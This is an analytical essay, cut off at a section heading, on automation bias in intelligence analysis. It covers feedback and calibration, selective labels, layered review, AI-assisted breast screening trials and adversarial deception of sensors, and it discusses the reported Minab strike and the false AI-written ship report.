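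Three sources told CNN that the military, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated alerts in its target-development software to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If this is accurate, people overrode correct alerts, which is closer to a doctor dismissing a useful drug alert than to automation bias. At least one analyst had also raised concerns. In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asks the Pentagon why it ignored them and why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should be removed.

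Sources disagree about AI's part in the strike. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled the target list and missed the changes in the images. They say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound was probably on a list that the US had built up over decades. Six months later, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Those officials named overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts, so the headline overstates the article's evidence. The Pentagon had nearly finished its report by October but planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report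 Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026).

Nobody has shown publicly that automation bias caused the strike. Investigators would have to identify someone who accepted a machine's output when contrary evidence was available, and give reasons to think the same person would have spared the school without the machine. The second part would be difficult because anyone working by hand from the same records would have found a naval base listed at those coordinates.

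Time pressure has more support as a cause, since CNN's sources said directly that haste led officials to skip the verification. AI could have contributed to that haste even if nobody trusted it too much. It made it possible to prepare 1,000 strikes for a single day, which left people with far more targets to check in the same 24 to 48 hours. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the system so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. That should make checking easier, provided the system uses information newer than the original record and officials do not bypass its warnings again.

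## Feedback on whether the analyst was right

An analyst needs to know roughly how often an aid is wrong to decide whether a check is worth the time. The developer's test results help, but the developer may have used easier material than the analyst does. People mostly learn how far to trust an aid by watching it succeed and fail, so they need to find out whether its answers were correct.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. In their third experiment, students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was right every time for some students and wrong every time for others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct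 answer that the student was, on average, 95% sure of.

When students learned the right answer after each conversation, the chatbot persuaded 67% of them to give up a correct answer if it had been right before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each figure comes from only about 50 students, but two earlier experiments by the same researchers showed the same pattern. In the earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the unreliable chatbot as wrong more often but followed it no less.

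A chatbot that is wrong four times in a row is an extreme case. Users should find it much harder to learn that an aid is unreliable when it fails on only one item in twenty. Analysts know their subject better than these students knew physics, which should help them notice mistakes on their own.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how often intuition fails, and Gary Klein for showing how well it serves professionals such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to map their differences and found that they mostly agreed about when professionals can trust their judgment. Skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, and people need long practice with "rapid and unequivocal" feedback to learn those cues.

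A nurse in a neonatal ward can learn to sense an infection before the blood test shows it, because sick infants show early signs and the test result soon arrives. A stock trader can't learn to sense next year's prices this way, because any reliable public sign would already have moved the price. Both may feel equally sure, but Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

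A 1992 review by James Shanteau sorted occupations by whether experience had produced real expertise. It had for test pilots and photo interpreters, but not for intelligence analysts. Doctors and nurses were on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Analysts probably belong on both lists too. Someone who searches satellite images for launchers does much the same work as a photo interpreter, whereas someone who forecasts a civil war has little to practise on. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* contrasts analysts with psychiatrists, who can draw on data from thousands of patients, while an analyst cannot observe thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war.

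Knowing when to doubt an aid is a skill, and it plausibly depends on the same two conditions that Kahneman and Klein described for intuitions. The aid's mistakes have to follow a pattern, such as confusing fuel trucks with launchers when there is snow on the ground. Users also have to see enough of those mistakes, and recognise them as mistakes, to learn the pattern. A software update can suddenly make what they learned useless by replacing the old errors with new ones.

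### Feedback in cockpits, clinics and agencies

Useful feedback arrives quickly, covers failures as well as successes, and comes from something other than the aid.

| Work | Speed | Completeness | Independence from the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | Seconds | Most failures show on another instrument or in how the aircraft flies | Separate instruments, and the ground itself |
| Breast screening | Weeks for a biopsy, up to years for a cancer found between screenings | Good for women who are recalled, slower and patchier for the rest | Laboratory examination of tissue |
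| Intelligence | Days to decades, or never | Partial, and mostly about items that somebody flagged | Often another report, which may rest on the same source |

Fast feedback does not guarantee careful monitoring. Pilots can learn correctly that their automation is excellent and then stop watching it. Volunteers in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues did this when the automation's reliability stayed constant. An individual radiologist may never hear what became of a patient, but a screening programme can match its old images with later diagnoses, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did, and tell its radiologists what they and the software missed.

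An intelligence agency has more trouble doing the same. For some judgments, such as why a foreign leader dismissed a general, there may be no agreed answer to check against, and an analyst who defers to a machine on such a question will learn nothing from doing so. When there is an answer, three things tend to keep it from the analyst or distort it.

### Misses that nobody follows up

Agencies investigate what looks suspicious and leave the rest, so users can see an aid's positive predictive value but not its sensitivity. Suppose an aid flags 100 of 1,000 items, and investigators find that 60 of them are real targets. The positive predictive value is 60%. If the 900 unflagged items contain another 40 targets, the sensitivity is also 60%, because the aid found 60 of 100 targets. The sensitivity would be 100% if the unflagged items contained no targets and 20% if they contained 240, but users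 would see the same 60 targets among the 100 flagged items.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, which arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome of a call is known only if staff decided to look into it.

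De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the usual corrections for an unrepresentative sample often fail here. One reason is that the people who choose which cases to pursue may know things that are not in the data, a difficulty that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also discusses. An analyst might open an unflagged image because an informant mentioned the site, and find a launcher there. That proves the software missed one launcher, but it can't be used to estimate how many the software missed at sites no informant mentioned.

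Medicine has this problem too, since surgeons take biopsies only from people who already look ill or have a suspicious scan. But an overlooked cancer usually grows until the patient notices it, while an analyst who overlooks a launcher may never find out, because the launcher can drive away.

The remedy is to examine a random sample of the unflagged items. In the example, a sample of 90 of the 900 would contain about four targets on average, and between one and seven about 19 times in 20. The estimated sensitivity would then range from 46% to 86%, which is crude but much better than no estimate. Inserted test images could also reveal misses.

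Acting on a flag can even produce evidence that appears to confirm it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and since he did not wash his hands in between, he gave them the disease. In a milder version of this problem, an intelligence agency that points more satellites at the sites its software flags will find more suspicious activity there than elsewhere, whether or not the software chose the sites well.

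### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If analysts warn of an attack and the government reacts, the enemy may lose the advantage of surprise and call the attack off. The warning then looks like a false alarm. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's remark that "successes may be indistinguishable from failures".

Suppose a warning system correctly detects ten planned attacks. The government puts its forces on alert each time, and the enemy backs down six times. Anyone who scores the system by counting attacks will record four hits and six false alarms, and conclude that it is right 40% of the time. A much worse system, with four correct alarms and six groundless ones, would have the same record.

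Doctors and pilots also act on warnings, but doing so does not usually destroy the evidence of whether the warning was right. A surgeon who removes a tumour can send it to a laboratory to check the diagnosis, and a pilot who climbs after a terrain warning can later check a map to see whether a mountain was ahead. If acting on an analyst's warning leads an enemy to abandon a plan, the only evidence of the plan may be in documents that nobody outside the enemy's government will read for decades.

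An apparent false alarm can damage the credibility of the person who raised it, as happened in Israel in 1973. According to Betts, the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had been wrong in May, and he complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers who played down the danger. Even if the May alarm was simply mistaken, Elazar would have lost just as much credibility by giving a correct warning that deterred an attack.

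Warnings that are confirmed by events are usually the ones that failed to prevent them. US agencies publicly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, including its likely timing, and The Cipher Brief's *Why correct intelligence often fails* calls the warning a success by any fair measure. If Moscow had called off the invasion, many people would have remembered the same warning as a false alarm.

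### Secrecy, and outcomes that arrive late

An analyst might help identify a courier but never be cleared to learn what the raid on the courier's house found. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011), part of a report on improving US intelligence analysis, lists secrecy among the natural barriers to learning, because an agency that examines its own performance may expose its sources and its doubts. Rules that protect a source can therefore prevent users of an automated aid from discovering that it misread the source's report.

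When analysts do learn the outcome, it may be months later, when they no longer remember their original judgment clearly. According to a text published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, people tend to overestimate how strongly they expected something once it has happened, and analysts rarely appear very surprised by events. An analyst who relied on a faulty machine summary in March might sincerely remember in September having doubted it. Analysts can guard against this by writing down their judgment, and how far it relied on the aid, before they know the outcome.

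### How a careful learner comes to trust too much

Missing feedback can mislead even someone who counts carefully. Suppose an aid fails in 5% of 400 uses, or 20 times, but its user notices only a tenth of the failures. The user estimates the failure rate with a simple rule:

estimated failure rate = (failures noticed + 1) / (uses + 2)

With no experience, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of failure. After 400 uses and two noticed failures, it gives 3/402, or about 0.7%. If the user had noticed all 20 failures, it would have given 21/402, or about 5.2%.

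More experience does not correct the mistake. After 4,000 uses, with 200 failures, of which the user noticed 20, the estimate is 21/4,002, or about 0.5%, and it will stay near there. The rule is sound, but the user counts every unnoticed failure as a success. It would be better to count only the uses whose outcome somebody had established. If the agency checked 40 of the 400 uses at random and found two failures, the same rule would give 3/42, or about 7%. That estimate is less precise but much closer to the true rate of 5%, which it would approach as the checks accumulated.

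An estimate of 0.7% also makes fewer checks seem worthwhile. A 12-minute check would seem justified only if a failure would lose about 27 hours of work, rather than four. Analysts who check less often notice fewer failures, so their estimate falls further and the aid seems even better.

### Scoring analysts' forecasts

Intelligence judgments can be scored. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In the internal versions of their reports, the analysts had attached a probability to each forecast, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts later determined what had happened.

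The researchers measured discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. A standard measure of it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection, and the analysts scored 0.94. This means that if an event that happened and one that did not were picked at random, the analysts would have given the first a higher probability about 94% of the time (counting ties as half). Senior analysts did somewhat better than junior ones.

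Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated analyst calls things 75% likely, they happen about 75% of the time. These analysts' probabilities were typically about 13 percentage points off, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. If their managers had changed every 75% to 90%, every 25% to 10%, and so on, the gap would have shrunk to under 5 points. Mandel and Barnes derived that correction from the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

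A forecaster can be right most of the time by predicting that nothing will happen. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted of having been wrong only twice. Measures of discrimination guard against this, because someone who gives every event the same probability scores 0.5. Easy questions could still have inflated the Canadian analysts' scores, but Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined this possibility in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* and found no support for it. They scored another 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely". Accuracy was again high, and the analysts were again too cautious.

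These results seem at odds with Kahneman and Klein's view that long-term political forecasting is close to hopeless. This may be partly because the Canadian forecasts mostly covered no more than about a year. They were also seldom one person's intuition, since managers reviewed them and colleagues often contributed, and the analysts knew they would have to defend them to sceptical readers. None of the studies involved a decision aid, so they can't show whether analysts would notice a machine's errors.

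The 2014 study shows how much feedback an agency could have. Of the 3,881 judgments in the reports it drew on, 1,562 (about 40%) were forecasts with a numerical probability and a clear outcome. The rest were explanations, conditional statements, or forecasts too vague to score. An agency could keep the same records for its software, noting what the software predicted, what the analyst thought beforehand, and what happened. Analysts would then not have to infer the software's error rate from the few failures they came across themselves.

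Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about a decade of the Canadian research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* and found that most agencies do not keep such records even for people. Analysts often resist putting numbers on their judgments, and managers may worry about what a scorecard would reveal. Without numbers, somebody has to guess the probability a report implied. An American study had people make such guesses, and a commentary on it, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that the guesses closely tracked the guessers' own opinions.

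Analysts seem to do better when they learn whether their judgments were right. David Mandel told the National Research Council's committee that simple training, part of a Canadian effort to give analysts this feedback, had significantly improved their performance with little disruption to their work. Mandel was describing his own programme, but his account fits the committee's report that weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who get plenty of clear feedback, are well calibrated.

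### Whether poor feedback leads to distrust instead

Analysts who rarely see an aid fail could just as well end up distrusting it as trusting it too much, though the argument so far has mostly implied the latter. People are likely to notice the embarrassing failures, and a single absurd mistake can count for more than it should. If the analyst gives each of the two failures noticed in 400 uses the weight of 25 ordinary ones, the rule gives 51/402, or about 13%, more than twice the true rate.

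Some experiments support this objection. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who had to correct a system's output judged it less accurate than other people did, whatever its real performance. Analysts who regularly correct a machine's translations might underrate it for the same reason. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes how users who cannot verify a system rely on other cues, including the way it communicates. Analysts might then trust a fluent summary too much and an accurate but clumsy one too little.

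Jones and colleagues expected people to distrust the chatbot until it proved itself, but trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when people learned that it had been wrong. In their fourth experiment, the chatbot persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. If analysts start out as trusting as the students in these experiments, poor feedback will leave them that way. Not all analysts will start out trusting, since the self-described experts in Hood's study were reluctant to use sophisticated algorithms from the start. An analyst who ignores an aid seldom finds out that it was right, so distrust can last just as long.

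The kind of aid also matters. When a detector searches for rare targets, investigators expose its false alarms one by one while its misses stay hidden, so users learn to doubt its flags but not to question it when it flags nothing. When a language model drafts summaries, both kinds of mistake can go unnoticed because few people return to the source reports, so initial trust is more likely to survive. Conversation was also more persuasive than a one-line hint in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, changing 42% of answers compared with 17%.

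Good feedback would not solve the whole problem either. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), people who receive it may not change their view of the aid at all, may change it too little, or may change it but go on relying on the aid as before. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned immediately that the chatbot had been wrong all four times. On the fifth question, which they had found hard, it still persuaded 61% of them.

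## Layered review and shared errors

A colleague may notice an aid's mistake even if the analyst never does. Agencies count on this when they have several people check a report before a minister reads it.

If the reviewers work independently, the chance that an error survives is the product of their miss rates:

chance of survival = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Here m₁ is the share of errors that the first reviewer misses, m₂ the share that the second misses, and so on. Three reviewers who each catch 70% of errors miss 30% each, so together they let through 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

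Reviewers are independent only if the second is as likely to catch an error that the first missed as one that the first caught. That fails when they all depend on the same source. Suppose that half the time all three see only the same machine-written draft, and that each of them then catches just 10% of errors. The share that survives is

0.5 × 0.3³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 37.8%.

If 50 reports in every 1,000 contained an error, about one would get through in the first case and 19 in the second.

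These reviewers let more errors through than the first three partly because they catch 40% of errors on average instead of 70%. But three independent reviewers who each caught 40% would let through 21.6%. The rest of the increase, to 37.8%, happens because these reviewers miss errors in the same reports.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind does little. A fourth would reduce the share of errors that every reviewer misses only to 33.2%. If instead one of the original three always read the sources, and so caught 70% of errors, the share would fall to 13.5%. An agency whose reviewers all depended on the draft half the time would need 13 reviewers to get below 13.5%.

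An agency could measure how independent its reviewers are by planting errors in practice drafts, much as airports insert test images into baggage X-rays. If two reviewers are independent and each misses 30 of 100 planted errors, about 9 errors should get past both of them. If 25 get past both, the second reviewer is catching only 5 of the 30 that the first missed.

### Two people watching one machine

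Airliners normally carry two pilots, partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested whether a second person also protects against the automation's mistakes. In the follow-up experiment, 96 students worked in pairs and 48 worked alone. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

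The second student made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, the 96 crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce (about 31%) and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. If two students each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events in six. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, but perhaps not a small one.

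One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. In groups of three, they made more than twice as many errors as when working alone.

Whether reduced effort cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how often each person would miss an error alone. Suppose that sharing a task doubles everyone's miss rate. Two people who would each miss 10% of errors alone then miss 20% each, but only 4% of errors are missed by both, so the pair does better than either would alone. If each would miss 31% alone, each now misses 62%, and 38% are missed by both, so the pair does worse. The break-even point is a solo miss rate of 25%. On this assumption, a second reviewer is least useful on errors that are hard to spot, which is where an agency most wants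 one.

Skitka's result may understate what a trained crew can do, because the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic and the students had never practised checking each other's work. A parallel NASA study found automation bias among real pilots flying in pairs, but it had no solo pilots for comparison, so it couldn't show whether the second pilot helped.

Unlike a flight crew, intelligence reviewers usually work one after another. A supervisor may skim a draft because three more people will read it, and the last of those three may assume that the others were careful.

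### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening offers better evidence on layered review, because screening programmes can later find out who had cancer. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A cancer gets past the first stage only if both readers miss it. But either reader can raise a false alarm, so the conference has to dismiss many cases. In one large German study, about 111 of every 1,000 women screened without AI reached the conference, which recalled about 38 of them.

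Even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Most missed cancers come to light as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. A third or fourth reader would not have caught the rest, because they would have seen the same image and the cancer was not recognisable on it.

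How much a second reader helps also depends on the kind of mistake, as the cancer-enriched study showed with the AI's false marks on calcium deposits and on masses.

Researchers have added AI at different points in double reading, and the point they choose affects how far its mistakes can spread. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, the AI was a third reader whose results the two radiologists could not see. A case with a high enough AI risk score went to the conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it, and three readers did better than two. This arrangement comes closest to the independence the formula requires, because the AI cannot influence the radiologists' first judgments.

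Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a different arrangement, called PRAIM, among 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose whether to use the AI software. Before they started reading, those who used it saw a "normal" tag on examinations that the AI classified as highly unsuspicious. The AI gave this tag to 57% of all examinations. A second feature, the "safety net" alert, appeared only after the radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious, and only if the AI had classified it as highly suspicious. The alert marked the spot and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

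With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women after statistical adjustment, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. They changed their judgment in response to 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, and 204 of those cases turned out to be cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have caught some of them.

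PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged as normal and then switched to other software for the rest. This left the AI group with fewer cancers to find, so the result depends on how well the researchers corrected for it. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. More than half of the adjusted increase consisted of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous. The study measured detection, recalls and biopsies but not interval cancers, so it can't show how many cancers the radiologists and the AI both missed.

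The two features of the software carry different risks of a shared error. The safety net appears only after a radiologist has judged the examination independently, so it can add a second opinion without replacing the first. The "normal" tag appears before the radiologist's judgment, and when both radiologists use the software, both see the same tag. That was the case for 107,769 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those where the AI gave no verdict. This could be a good use of their time if the tag is nearly always right. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may "exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms. Radiologists in the AI group still found 20 cancers in examinations with the tag, but how many they overlooked will become clear only after two or three years of follow-up.

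MASAI, the large Swedish trial, went further and removed the second reader from most cases. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots on the images for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, which implies that roughly nine in ten examinations in the AI group had only one human reader.

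Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the trial's final results. Over the two years after screening, doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. The researchers had set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. The difference between the groups, which ecancer presents as a 12% reduction, could easily be due to chance.

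Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. However, the benefit looks smaller when measured by interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Unless chance explains part of the gap, the other 65 would have appeared later or never caused trouble.

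MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can do at least as well as two without it, though the trial tested a single AI system in a single country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. It is weaker evidence that relying on the AI does no harm. When the AI gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist read the mammogram, probably without a warning mark, and so had less help in the cases where the AI was wrong. The trial measured the net effect, so better detection of other cancers could have outweighed any harm in these cases.

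An intelligence agency might want to copy MASAI by assigning one reviewer to routine reports and several to risky ones, but it would first need a reliable way to tell them apart. The MASAI system's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, and an agency seldom has ground truth for anywhere near that many reports. All the radiologists in these studies also had the mammogram in front of them, while a reviewer of an intelligence report may have only the report.

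### How agencies review a report

A draft typically goes first to the analyst's supervisor, who judges whether the argument is coherent. Editors improve its clarity and format and compare it with what the agency has said before. In a step called coordination, analysts from other offices or agencies who cover related subjects read the draft and can ask for changes or record a disagreement. Urgent reports may skip some of these steps.

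In the United States, the reviewers are supposed to apply Intelligence Community Directive 203. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces the directive to a law Congress passed in 2004, after US agencies wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The directive requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources, and it sets nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, keep evidence separate from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. Their reports must also be relevant, logical and accurate, explain any change from earlier judgments, and use visual material where it helps.

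A reviewer who has only the text can apply many of these standards by checking whether the argument is logical, considers alternatives and expresses uncertainty. The reviewer needs the sources to judge whether the report describes them correctly and whether it presents someone's interpretation as evidence. A language model can produce a draft that does well on everything a reviewer can check from the text alone but is still false.

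McMahon, then a serving US intelligence analyst, gives an example of how this happens. A surveillance team watches a suspected spy drive through stop lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. An AI summary might state that the suspect drove "evasively". Reviewers who read only the summary would all start from that interpretation, and none would consider that the driver might have been lost or drunk. McMahon wants AI tools to quote and cite the original documents so that analysts can check such claims. He also notes that Directive 203 does not explicitly address technology's role in analysis.

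There are no public figures on how often reviewers open the sources, but many have a strong reason not to, because checking is slow. If each check takes 12 minutes, as in the earlier example, verifying a report with 20 factual claims takes one reviewer four hours and three reviewers a total of 12. Some reviewers will also lack the clearance to see the sources.

Coordination is the most promising layer, because an analyst at another agency may have separate sources and an opinion formed before the draft arrived. But separate reports at two agencies can come from the same original source. The mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq was coordinated between agencies, yet its claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. An enemy can cause the same failure deliberately by fooling several sensors with one deception plan. AI can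 also cause it if agencies give the same intercept to the same model, because their analysts may agree after reading the same mistranslation.

An agency could restore some independence by having one reviewer look at the main sources and write down a conclusion before reading the draft. Radiologists in PRAIM did something similar when they judged an examination before the safety net could appear. For a long report, this kind of review would take nearly as much time as rewriting it, so it would make sense mainly for reports that could lead to the use of force.

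### The false report about a Chinese ship

A report that circulated in the spring of 2026 nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. It claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that September that the claim was false, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

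The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's account, the command's Pacific branch supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which the analyst put into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the ship's cargo.

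The analyst had AI write up this result in the usual format of an intelligence report, and then sent the report out. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product. It may also have removed signs that would have prompted questions. An officer who received a chatbot's answer pasted into an email would probably have asked where it came from.

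The military began preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

It is unclear whether the analyst showed automation bias, because it isn't known whether contrary evidence, such as a readable copy of the manifest, was available. According to CNN, the officials who acted on the report learned that AI had helped produce it only when they made the late check. Until then, they were trusting a colleague and a familiar kind of document. The cockpit and clinical experiments are a poor guide to the officials' behaviour, because participants nearly always knew which advice came from the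 aid.

This is an argument for labelling the AI-generated claims in a report, so that readers at least know which ones to check. But a label may not be enough, since the word "Verify" made no significant difference to Skitka's students. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output, so labels would also mean different things in different places. One advantage of this variety is that different systems are less likely to make the same mistake.

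CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Its account does not make clear whether the mistake began with the manifest, the intercepted signals or the way the chatbot combined them. It is also unclear whether a supervisor or editor saw the report before it went out, or what made officials look again. If nobody reviewed the report, a layer of review was missing. If three people reviewed it and all read only the text, the incident is a real example of the 37.8% calculation.

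The account rests entirely on unnamed sources. Four people told CNN about the plans to intercept the ship, but only two of them described the boarding party, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN's article at length. One of those two and another source said that aircraft were in the air. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The incident also does not show how common such errors are, because the public heard about it only after somebody caught the mistake.

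IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate both this incident and the Minab school strike. The senators called the ship report only a "potential" case of AI hallucination, meaning false output that a model presents as fact.

The Minab strike may show a different weakness in layered review. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, investigators found that an intelligence analyst had written a note about the school, but others missed it and the military's computer systems did not exchange information. If so, one layer caught the error and the strike went ahead anyway. The survival formula holds only if every error that is caught is also corrected. If reviewers catch 70%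 of errors but only half of their warnings reach somebody who acts on them, each reviewer effectively stops 35% of errors, and three reviewers let about 27% through.

The senators also wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Review cannot guarantee this. Three fully independent reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would still let through about one error in 37, even if everyone heeded their warnings. An agency therefore also has to decide which actions it will allow on the basis of a single report. For example, it could require a second, separately sourced report before anyone boards a ship.

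## An adversary who deceives sensors and analysts

A second report from a separate source protects well against honest mistakes, but an enemy may be able to make both reports wrong. Rarity, haste, feedback and review vary by degree, so researchers can in principle measure how automation bias changes as each increases. An enemy is a different kind of condition because it can study a detector and choose the cases where it fails. The detector's past error rate may therefore be a poor guide to its future one. In a clinic, the software's error rate last year is a fair guide to next year's, because the cancers that reach the clinic do not depend on which software it has bought.

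Suppose an aid misses 2% of missile launchers in ordinary scenes and 60% in scenes of some unusual kind, such as broken snow under a low sun. If 98% of launchers stand in ordinary scenes, the average miss rate is

0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 60% = 3.16%,

or about 3.2%. An enemy who has discovered the weak scenes and can keep every launcher in them raises the miss rate to 60% without touching the software. If the enemy can keep only 30% of its launchers there, the miss rate is 19.4%. This is the reweighting formula of Pearl and Bareinboim, except that the enemy chooses the weights. An agency can use it only if it knows which scenes are weak and how badly the aid does in them.

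Random testing may not reveal that. A test on 100 randomly chosen launchers would include an average of about two in weak scenes, but about 13% of the time it would include none. If only one launcher in 10,000 stood in a weak scene, a test on 1,000 would include none about 90% of the time. The enemy does not have to search at random, and it gets better feedback than the analyst because it knows where its launchers are and can see which ones get bombed.

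Past accuracy then misleads even a careful user. An analyst who somehow learned the truth about 500 launchers would have correctly found that the aid missed about 16 of them, or 3%. But that rate applies only to the places where the enemy used to put its launchers. A patient enemy might also avoid the scenes where the aid does poorly until the day of an attack, so the aid's record would look excellent beforehand. The misses would then fall on the launchers that mattered most, so multiplying the average miss rate by the average loss would understate the harm.

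### Two sensors and one plan

Agencies often use several sensors so that one can catch what another misses. If a camera and a radio receiver each miss 10% of launchers and fail independently, together they miss 1%.

But one plan can defeat both. A launcher under a roof with its radio switched off is invisible to the camera and silent to the receiver. Suppose the enemy hides 20% of its launchers this way and the sensors work as before on the rest. Together they miss

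0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 1% = 20.8%.

Each sensor alone now misses 28% of launchers. An agency that measured this and multiplied the two rates would expect both to miss 7.8% of launchers, well under half the true figure, because the sensors' misses are not independent. The survival formula for reviewers fails for the same reason, but the dependence between reviewers is usually an accident of how they work, whereas here the adversary has planned it.

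### Hiding the real and showing the false

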